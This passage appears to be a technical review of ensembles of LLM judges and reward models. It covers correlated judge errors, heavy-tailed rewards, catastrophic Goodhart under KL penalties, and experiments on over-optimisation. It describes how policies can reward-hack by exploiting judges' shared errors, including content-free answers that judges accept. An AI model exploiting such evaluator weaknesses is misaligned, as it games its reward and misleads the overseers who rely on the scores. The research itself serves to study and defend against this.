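| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

As more judges are added, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches a limit of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never raises this above 2. If the shared error is the only source of correlation, ρ is the fraction of each judge's error variance that comes from the shared error.

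### Why disagreement misses the shared error

Disagreement here is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer, as in the variance-penalised objective. It depends on how far each judge's score is from the ensemble mean. Subtracting that mean from a judge's score removes quality and the shared error, which are the same for every judge, and leaves only the judge's own offset and its own error, each measured from the ensemble's average.

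Assume that the offsets are equal, and write C for the variance of the shared error and U for the variance of each judge-specific error. Then

- variance of the mean error = C + U/J
- expected disagreement = U × (J − 1)/J

Suppose two ensembles each have five judges, with a total error variance of 1 per judge. In the first, C is 0.9 and U is 0.1, so the mean error has a variance of 0.92 and the expected disagreement is 0.08. In the second, C is 0 and U is 1, so the variance is 0.20 and the expected disagreement is 0.80. The judges in the second ensemble disagree ten times as much, but their mean is far more accurate. If the judges' offsets differ, they add to the disagreement without affecting which answer has the highest mean.

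Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the scores can detect the error the judges share, unless one adds assumptions or outside information. Each score is the sum of the answer's quality and the judge's error. If a quantity varies between answers and averages zero, one can therefore add it to each answer's quality and subtract it from every judge's error without changing any score. For example, if half the answers have a confident tone, the quantity could be +1 for those and −1 for the rest. Since the scores don't change, neither do the judges' disagreement, the correlations between their scores or anything else computed from them.

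The data could mean that confident answers are better, or that they are no better and every judge overrates them. Choosing between these explanations requires either information from outside the ensemble, such as exact answers or human checks, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

### Measuring errors against another judge

Many studies measure each judge's error as its difference from a stronger, held-out judge, so the held-out judge's own errors enter every measurement. Suppose four judges and the held-out judge all have independent errors with a variance of 1. Each of the four measured errors then has a variance of 2, and each pair has a covariance of 1. The four judges' errors appear to have a correlation of 0.5, which would make them worth 1.6 independent judges, when they are really worth four.

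Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, but they measured the errors against a held-out reward model, so part of the apparent correlation may come from that model's noise. However, if the held-out model shares a mistake with the ensemble, subtracting its scores cancels the mistake and makes the judges look more independent than they are.

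Two held-out judges with independent errors would solve the noise problem. Measuring every error against each held-out judge and taking the covariance of the two measurements cancels the held-out judges' separate noise. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate was 1.63 with one noisy held-out judge and 0.62 with two. Real held-out judges with independent errors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on open-ended prompts. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on the mathematics and −0.21 on the open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

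### How the excess grows with the search

Write v for the variance of the ensemble's mean error and K for the number of candidates, which was n in best-of-n. Afrin and Shihab assume that the errors are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve. The winner's expected overstatement, which is its score minus its true quality, is then at most the average prompt offset plus

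√(2 v log K)

The proof bounds the largest error among the K candidates. For any λ > 0, e^(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(λ × error) over all K candidates. Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, each term in the sum averages at most e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2, and minimising this bound over λ gives the formula.

With σ = 1, the bound gives:

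| Judges | Correlation | Candidates | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 32 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 32 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 3.3 |

Five judges lower the bound by about a fifth, but a wider search more than cancels this. Since v is σ² divided by the effective number of judges, an ensemble has the same bound as one judge when log K is multiplied by that number. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 therefore reach 2.63 at about 320 candidates. Even with an unlimited number of such judges, the bound returns to 2.63 at 32², or 1,024, candidates.

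A second bound covers the quality lost by picking the wrong candidate. If the winner is worse than the best candidate, their errors must differ by at least as much as their quality. The errors cannot differ by more than the gap between the largest and smallest errors, so the expected loss is at most twice the bound above, or 4.08 for five judges and 32 candidates.

Both results are upper limits, and the limit on lost quality is very loose. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and search size, with normally distributed quality and errors. The overstatement never exceeded 56 per cent of its limit, and the lost quality never exceeded 12 per cent of its limit.

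The setting of the simulation is simple enough to calculate what typically happens. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the errors, and the correlation between judges is again 0.5. The winner then has these expected values, measured from the average answer:

| Judges | Candidates | Quality | Shared error | Judge-specific error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 2.93 |
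| 5 | 32 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.30 | 4.87 |

With five judges, the winner is better and its score is less inflated than with one judge. But its shared error is slightly larger, because judge-specific errors have less influence on the selection. Five-sixths of the remaining error is shared.

In this simple model, quality also keeps rising as the search widens, although the gap between score and quality grows. Gao and colleagues observed a fall in quality, so some assumption of the model must fail in practice.

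The bounds describe sampling from a fixed distribution of answers. Afrin and Shihab extend them to a search that reacts to earlier scores, provided that the judges' errors still average zero and stay sub-Gaussian whatever the search has already found. Training can break this condition by moving the policy towards answers that the judges systematically overrate, so the bounds give no guarantee for reinforcement learning.

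### A test with real judges

To test ensembles on real errors, Afrin and Shihab formed all 31 possible subsets of five reward models. A language model with 360 million parameters generated up to 32 candidate answers for each of 320 GSM8K problems, and quality was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They tuned the combining rules on some of the problems and kept 120 for the final test.

With 32 candidates, choosing answers by the mean score of all five judges gave about three more correct answers per hundred problems than using a single judge did on average (a difference of 0.028, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.003 to 0.058). This benefit was small and only just distinguishable from zero. The ensemble clearly reduced inflated scores, lowering overstatement by 0.107 (interval from 0.080 to 0.139).

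No combining rule did reliably better or worse than the plain mean on quality. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct candidate, and the mean selected a correct one on 12. The minimum, a penalty for disagreement and a weighting based on the measured covariances each did so on 13. CARE, a method designed to estimate hidden influences common to the judges, did so on 11, and the best single judge on 9. These counts differ from the mean's by one to three problems.

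The generator solved only 3 per cent of the items, so the test had few correct answers for distinguishing between the rules. It also covered only one task and one generator. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error from their measurements, but with 80 pairs of answers the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, against a typical estimated variance of 0.017. All 855 limits they calculated were as wide as the scoring scale allowed. They estimate that a useful limit would require roughly 100,000 pairs.

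They also ran a small experiment that trained models on preference data from either prompts on which the judges disagreed or randomly chosen prompts. Across three pairs of training runs, the difference on a held-out judge averaged 0.023, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three pairs are too few to show whether choosing prompts by disagreement helps.

### One huge error or several moderate ones?

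Whether the judges' errors are sub-Gaussian also affects which judges have overrated the winning answer. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, gives the example of a class of 50 students. If their total height is unusually large, many of them are probably rather tall. If they have about a million Instagram followers in total, one student is probably a celebrity. Wierman calls the first case a conspiracy and the second a catastrophe.

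Heights are *light-tailed* and follower counts are *heavy-tailed*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) gives a more formal version of the catastrophe principle, in which the sum of independent heavy-tailed quantities is about as likely to exceed a very high level as the largest of them is.

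Suppose three judges with independent errors overrate an answer by 4 points on average. All three might be wrong by 4 points, or one might be wrong by 12 and the others exactly right. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, three errors of 4 points are e^48 times as likely as one of 12, a factor of about 7 × 10²⁰. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the single 12-point error is about 27 times as likely as the three 4-point errors. The exponential distribution is the boundary between these cases, because when positive errors follow it, every way of dividing the 12 points among the judges is equally likely.

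When judge-specific errors are heavy-tailed, optimising against the mean score usually exploits a single judge's error. The minimum, the median and a penalty for disagreement all help in this case, because that judge's score stands far apart from the others. They help much less when the judges' errors follow bell curves of equal spread. The mean error and the disagreement are then statistically independent, so a badly overrated answer shows no more disagreement than any other. This would fit the result on GSM8K, where no conservative rule clearly beat the mean, though that test could have missed a modest advantage.

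A single judge can also account for most of the error when the tails are light, if it is much noisier than the others. Suppose one of five independent judges has errors with a standard deviation of 3 and the other four have a standard deviation of 1. The noisy judge supplies 9/13, or 69 per cent, of both the total variance and the expected error in an answer with a high mean score.

Heavy tails also make a wide search more dangerous. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies errors whose probability of exceeding t falls roughly as e^(−t^θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The expected largest of n errors then grows at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ), which is the square root of log n for a bell curve (θ = 2). Going from 32 to 10,000 candidates multiplies this term by 1.6 when θ is 2, by 2.7 when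 θ is 1, and by 7 when θ is 0.5.

### How heavy tails defeat a KL penalty

Developers often rely on a KL penalty to keep a policy's outputs within the range that its judges score reliably. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, because some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

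Their construction leaves almost all of the policy's behaviour alone and slightly raises the probability of extreme rewards. Suppose the chance that the starting policy earns more than t points is t^(−3). The new policy earns more than 1,000 points on 1 per cent of its answers, which adds at least 10 points to its average reward. The starting policy did this with probability 10^(−9), so the KL divergence is about

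0.01 × log(0.01 / 10^(−9)) ≈ 0.16 nats

A more extreme version, earning more than 100,000 points on one answer in 10,000, adds the same 10 points but requires even fewer nats, about 0.0025. If rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, earning more than 1,000 points on 1 per cent of answers would require about 5,000 nats.

If the extreme rewards come from a judge's errors, this policy is no better than the one it started from, because nearly all its answers are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They proved that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think reward and divergence would more likely rise together.

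A similar result holds when one selects only answers whose reward exceeds some threshold, assuming that error is independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of the selected answers back to that of the starting policy. If the error is light-tailed enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as the threshold rises.

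Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. The order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average probability ratio, whereas the KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm. In the example above, the policy that exceeds 1,000 points would have an order-2 divergence of about 11.5 instead of a KL divergence of 0.16, and the one that exceeds 100,000 points would have about 16 instead of 0.0025, so the more extreme policy now has the larger divergence. For the kind of tails they study, Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the average reward.

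They also conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart, because the winner's reward grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). This bound limits how much the reward can inflate, but it does not protect quality. Selecting the best of a very large number of samples resembles selecting above a very high threshold, where Kwa and colleagues found that the benefit can disappear.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against a single reward model, whose scores they made heavy-tailed by raising their size to a power of up to 10. The relation between the training score and the score from a stronger reward model became erratic with a KL penalty, but was steadier with higher-order Rényi penalties. Zhang and colleagues stress that the heavy tails were artificial. The experiments also did not involve an ensemble.

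### Why bounded scores help

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If scores run from 0 to 1, a trick that works on 1 per cent of answers can add at most 0.01 to the average. To gain more, the policy has to change many of its answers, and a KL penalty can limit that change.

In an ensemble, bounding the scores also limits how far one judge can outweigh the rest. With a single judge, compressing the scores into a fixed range without changing their order has no effect on best-of-n, because the same answer still comes first. When an ensemble averages its judges' scores, compression can change the winner, because a huge error in one score no longer outweighs moderate differences in the others. When it takes the minimum score instead, one bounded judge is enough to cap the combined score.

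GRPO limits the effect of one extreme score by dividing by the group's standard deviation. But an enormous score inflates that deviation so much that, in a group of 16, the other 15 answers all get an advantage of about −0.26, and the differences between their scores are lost.

Compression discards useful information when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system whose clipped rewards would not distinguish a very large loss from an even larger one. Reward hacking also remains possible when scores have a fixed range. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) analyses scores between 0 and 1 and warns that rare, very high scores can still dominate selection.

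### Over-optimisation without heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, are heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and the larger model's scores on the Llama texts looked close to a bell curve. The larger model's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found little to exploit. Using the best sequence on 1 per cent of answers would require 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. In both studies, sampling could have missed rare extreme scores.

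If errors are light-tailed, heavy tails do not explain the falls in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the size of a judge's error depends on the quality of the answer, contrary to the assumption of independence.

One of their examples has quality following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly. For answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1, it adds a bell-curve error with a variance of 4. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and nothing is heavy-tailed. Yet answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, while those that score above 3 average only 0.34. At the higher threshold, most of the selected answers are mediocre ones that the judge happened to overrate. (Kwa and colleagues state that average quality goes to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually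 climbs back towards 1, because the better middling answers need less luck to pass, but it does not grow without limit as it would with independent errors.)

Whether an ensemble helps here depends on how correlated the judges' errors are. Averaging five judges whose errors on middling answers are independent reduces the error variance from 4 to 0.8, and the answers that score above 3 then have an average quality of about 2.1. If all five judges make the same errors, the average quality stays at 0.34.

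## How independent are language-model judges of one another?

The main argument for using many judges is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that voters choose between two options, that each is right with the same probability above one half, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time with three voters, 90 per cent with nine, and 98 per cent with 25.

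Language-model judges usually do better than chance, but their errors are correlated because some questions mislead most of them. Suppose that judges are right 90 per cent of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 30 per cent of the time on the rest. One judge is then right 78 per cent of the time. A majority vote among five is right 82.6 per cent of the time, but a vote among nine is right only 81.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy keeps falling towards 80 per cent as more judges join, because a larger panel is more likely to get the misleading questions wrong.

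### What nine judges are worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how far real judges depart from independence, using nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item in these three datasets had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. In the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judge chooses the better of two answers.

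Kohli recorded whether each judge was right or wrong on every item and correlated these records for all 36 pairs of judges. On MNLI, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391. The formula for the effective number of judges from the previous section then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

A second estimate, which does not assume that all pairs are equally correlated, gave 2.16. Kohli predicted the accuracy of an independent panel by simulating judges with the same individual error patterns but no influence on one another's votes.

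| Dataset | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Predicted accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

At these correlations, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 to 3.1 independent votes. On MNLI, five judges were equivalent to 1.96 votes, and the other four added 0.22. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, but Kohli needed the correct labels to identify it, and a developer without them could easily pick a worse one.

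A much larger panel did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on items from the same three language-inference datasets and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also estimated that 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would reproduce the spread of human labels as accurately as the 32 models did. A third measure, based on how varied the models' deviations from the human labels were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. But a high figure on this measure does not guarantee a better panel, because Li and colleagues constructed a panel in which both this variety and the error increased.

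Some of the correlation comes from ambiguous items, on which people disagree too. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and found that the ten were worth 5.8 independent votes on MNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. By the formula, the correlation between human labels is therefore about 0.08 on MNLI and 0.16 on AlphaNLI, compared with 0.39 and 0.33 for the models. This suggests that ambiguity explains little of the models' correlation on MNLI but perhaps half of it on AlphaNLI.

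Changing the prompt or the sampling did not make the judges more independent. With a reworded question, a reversed list of labels or more random sampling, the MNLI panel was still worth only 2.15 to 2.17 independent votes. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, their average correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2 per cent.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

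Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if wrong choices were random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

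On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also agreed more often, even after allowing for such links. Their estimates for Helm imply that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, agree on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

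Perhaps strong models agree only because the few questions they still miss have one very tempting wrong option. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, checked this and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Their measure of similarity, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

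Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they were independent. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions would agree 65 per cent of the time. If they instead agree 80 per cent of the time, CAPA is 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to the options instead of their final choices. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes.

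Both studies found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. They cover models available by early 2025 and rely mostly on multiple-choice questions, so the trend might differ for newer models or for judgements of long answers. Kohli's more recent panel suggests that choosing the strongest judge from each developer is a poor way to get independent judges. The seven judges chosen this way were worth 1.93 independent votes, while seven chosen at random from all nine were worth 2.09 on average. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

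Similar mistakes also bias judging, because a judge tends to mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without showing the judges the correct answers. Each judge favoured models that resembled it. With accuracy held constant, the partial correlation between score and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One large Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41).

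In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues measured how much judges favour answers from their own model family. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from every pair of those families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. The study then compared the support each family's answers got from its own judge with the support the same answers got from the other three. All four families did better with their own judge, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 (Gemma), with an average of 6.7. This comparison helps separate bias from answer quality. Simply counting how often each judge preferred its own family gave the Qwen judge a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge almost none, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

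A constant bonus of this kind would do little harm in GRPO, because all the answers in a group come from the same policy. But the judges also assigned higher probability to text from their own family, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability causes the preference. If it does, a policy could gain reward by writing text that is more predictable to its judges, because predictability varies among the answers in a group.

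### How often every judge fails at once

The effective number of judges is calculated from correlations between pairs of judges, so it does not determine the probability that all of them fail on the same answer.

Two panels of three judges can have the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all three judges err together. In the first panel, four outcomes are equally likely: all three judges err, only judge 1 errs, only judge 2 errs, or only judge 3 errs. In the second, four outcomes are also equally likely: no judge errs, or exactly one of the three possible pairs errs. In both panels, each judge errs half the time and the errors of any two judges have zero correlation. All three judges err together 25 per cent of the time in the first panel and never in the second.

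*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that this ambiguity exists for any group of three or more models, and measures its size for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations of all the pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. A simpler statistical model that used only the average correlation was accurate for two language models, but its prediction for all 67 was about 2.5 times too low. Because the observed rate rests on only 17 problems, it is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. In a second test, 18 models all failed on the same 5 of 63 difficult programming problems.

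The probability of a joint failure matters most when a policy is optimising against the judges. Suppose again that 2 per cent of bad answers fool every judge, and that ten judges each pass 10 per cent of the rest independently. The average correlation between their errors is only 0.15, and the ten are equivalent to 4.2 independent judges, which is more than any of Kohli's panels was. But a policy trained on their unanimous verdict would still learn to produce the answers that fool them all.

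The format of a task also affects how often models all fail on the same question. Chen found no multiple-choice question from the science test GPQA-Diamond that every model missed. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, they all failed on 10 of 79. Five language models graded these answers, so some of the ten failures may be errors shared by the graders.

Chen measured how often models fail to answer questions, not how often judges pass bad answers. Kohli's data are closer to judging. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51 they all gave the same wrong label, so 9 per cent of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong. However, 36 of the 51 came from the one-third of items on which people disagreed most, so some of these verdicts may be defensible.

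### When panels do help

Much of the appeal of panels comes from an early study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which compared GPT-4 with a panel of three cheaper models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three question-answering datasets, chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87 for the panel, and 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4. Its rankings of chat models also correlated more closely with those of human voters, at 0.92 compared with 0.82 for GPT-4.

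Part of GPT-4's disadvantage came from the prompt. On the first dataset, telling it not to overthink raised its agreement from 0.63 to 0.73, still below the panel's. The panel's lead over its best member was much smaller, at 0.014 and 0.004 on two of the datasets, and on the third, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. Verga and colleagues left testing on mathematics and reasoning for later work.

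Kohli attributes the apparent conflict with these results to Verga and colleagues comparing their panel with the average judge. But Verga and colleagues also reported each member's results, and the panel beat all three members on two of the three datasets. The members' relative quality may explain more of the conflict. On the first dataset, the three judges' agreement with people differed by only 0.023, so no judge was weak enough to lower the panel's agreement with people by much.

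Chen's experiments support this explanation. Across 455 groups of three models with unequal abilities, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best model on a hard benchmark. When the models were about equally accurate, combining answers from different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining the same number of answers from the best model.

Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two members with lower-ranked models that made different mistakes. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and their measure of variety rose by 25 to 56 per cent. They used human labels to find good replacements, so a developer would need a labelled sample to do the same.

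### Separating quality from shared biases

In *CARE* (2026), Zhao, Shin and colleagues try to remove judges' shared errors without using labels. They assume that the judges' scores depend on an answer's quality and on other influences, such as length or style, that affect several judges at once. Their method separates links between particular judges from influences that many of them share. The version for numerical scores then takes the strongest shared influence to be quality, and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it.

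CARE assumes that quality is the strongest influence on the judges' scores. It needs an assumption because Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone are not enough to distinguish quality from a shared error. This one makes sense when answers range from poor to excellent. It may fail late in training, when a policy's answers are similar in quality but still differ in some feature that all the judges overrate. CARE could then treat that feature as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when the assumption is in doubt.

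They tested CARE with 11 to 20 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On six datasets of numerical ratings, its error was 5 to 33 per cent lower than that of the plain mean. One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of the six other datasets, where the judges classified texts or chose between answers. CARE showed no such advantage in Afrin and Shihab's small GSM8K experiment.

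The test most relevant to reward hacking used answers with no real content, such as a single punctuation mark or the words "Thought process:". Even with the correct answer available for comparison, a majority of the judges accepted 44 to 67 per cent of these answers, depending on the type. CARE accepted none for two of the six types but 37 to 50 per cent for the other four.

### Judges on answers that nobody has tested

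Apart from such deliberate attacks, these studies measure judges on fixed sets of questions and answers. Training moves the policy towards answers that earn more reward, which may be rare or absent in the test data. A trick that fools all nine judges but occurs in only one of every 10,000 answers would have almost no effect on their measured correlation, and a random test set of 1,000 answers would miss it about nine times out of ten. But if each round of training doubled its frequency, it would appear in more than 80 per cent of the policy's answers after 13 rounds.

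Measuring the effective number of judges again during training could also mislead. If the policy learns to exploit one judge, that judge's errors may become less correlated with those of the others. The effective number would then rise even as the average score became less reliable.

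## Do conservative objectives over reward-model ensembles prevent over-optimisation?

Testing whether a policy exploits its judges' mistakes requires optimising it against an ensemble while tracking target quality. Two teams did this with reward models in 2023 and reached different conclusions. Coste and colleagues found that conservative objectives (the minimum and the variance penalty) almost eliminated over-optimisation. *Helping or Herding?*, from a Google team, found that ensembles reduced it, but that some reward hacking remained because all the reward models made the same mistakes.

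### Five reward models that differ only by seed

Coste and colleagues used the gold-judge design with open models. Their gold judge was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They used it to label which answer was better in pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. In one version of the data, they flipped a random 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

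Each ensemble contained five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same labels. They differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In the main experiments, the reward models had 44 million parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion.

In best-of-n with clean labels, no ensemble over-optimised, even at n = 12,500. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble's mean score eventually lowered the gold score, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. All three rules still ended with gold scores well above a single reward model's, by up to about 30 per cent on clean labels and 75 per cent on noisy ones.

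Win rates are easier to interpret than percentages of a reward-model score, which depend on where the score's zero lies. With noisy labels, answers chosen by the ensemble's mean score beat those chosen by a single reward model on 57.8 per cent of prompts, according to the gold judge. The figures for the minimum and the variance penalty were 58.3 and 58.2 per cent. In this test, combining the scores conservatively therefore added very little to the benefit of having five reward models.

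The combining rule mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that changes the policy in many small steps. With noisy labels and reward models of 7 million parameters, a policy trained on the mean beat one trained on a single reward model only 50.8 per cent of the time. Training on the minimum raised this to 57.9 per cent, and using the variance penalty raised it to 59.0 per cent. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the mean reached 56.2 per cent and the variance penalty 63.1 per cent.

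The judges' disagreement suggests why. The variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean of noisy reward models, but only by about 20 per cent under the variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore let the policy drift towards answers on which the judges disagreed, as one would expect if it was exploiting individual judges.

But neither conservative objective prevented over-optimisation by itself during PPO. Without a KL penalty, the gold score still fell, though less than with a single reward model. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the fall without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that it lowered the final gold score. With the small penalty, the ensembles stayed stable even in a longer run of 10,000 steps.

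Four or five reward models were enough, and the size of the variance penalty made little difference within a reasonable range. The reward model with the worst validation loss did not over-optimise in best-of-n, while others with a better loss did. A developer choosing among five candidates by validation loss could not have picked out the safe one, which is a good argument for ensembles in general.

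The sample answers show that conservatively trained policies can still make factual errors. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model repeated that the airport was "a major hub" until it ran out of space. The two conservatively trained policies did not get stuck repeating themselves, but one placed Seattle–Tacoma airport 43 miles from the city and the other about 70 miles east of it, when it is roughly 14 miles to the south. A reward model with 44 million parameters is unlikely to encode the distance, and adding four more copies does not correct this.

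### Different pretraining and human preferences

The ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* were more varied. The Google team pretrained five versions of T5, an older Google language model, with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. They combined these into *pretraining ensembles*, whose five members each came from a different pretrained model, and *fine-tuning ensembles*, whose five members all came from the same one.

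Two of the three tasks used human preferences. In TL;DR, the policy summarised Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness, it continued a conversation as an assistant. In the third task, XSum/NLI, the policy summarised news articles and the reward models scored whether each summary was consistent with its article.

The 25 reward models performed almost identically on ordinary validation data. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, predicted 71.4 per cent of the TL;DR preferences correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Their scores differed much more on summaries that one of them had selected. With best-of-64, the selecting model's average score for the chosen summary rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Reward models with the same pretraining gave those summaries 2.63 on average, and those with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The apparent gain therefore shrank to nearly nine-tenths of its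 size when scored by models with the same pretraining, and to about three-quarters when scored by models with different pretraining.

This is why the pretraining ensembles did better. The next table gives the percentage of prompts on which T5-XXL, a T5 model in the 11-billion-parameter class, scored the selected answer above one from the starting policy. The small reward models have 220 million parameters and the large ones 3 billion. The searches used 64 candidates for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness.

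| Reward | TL;DR, small | TL;DR, large | Helpfulness, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 70.0 | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Pretraining ensemble, median | 71.5 | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 72.7 | 88.3 | 79.2 |

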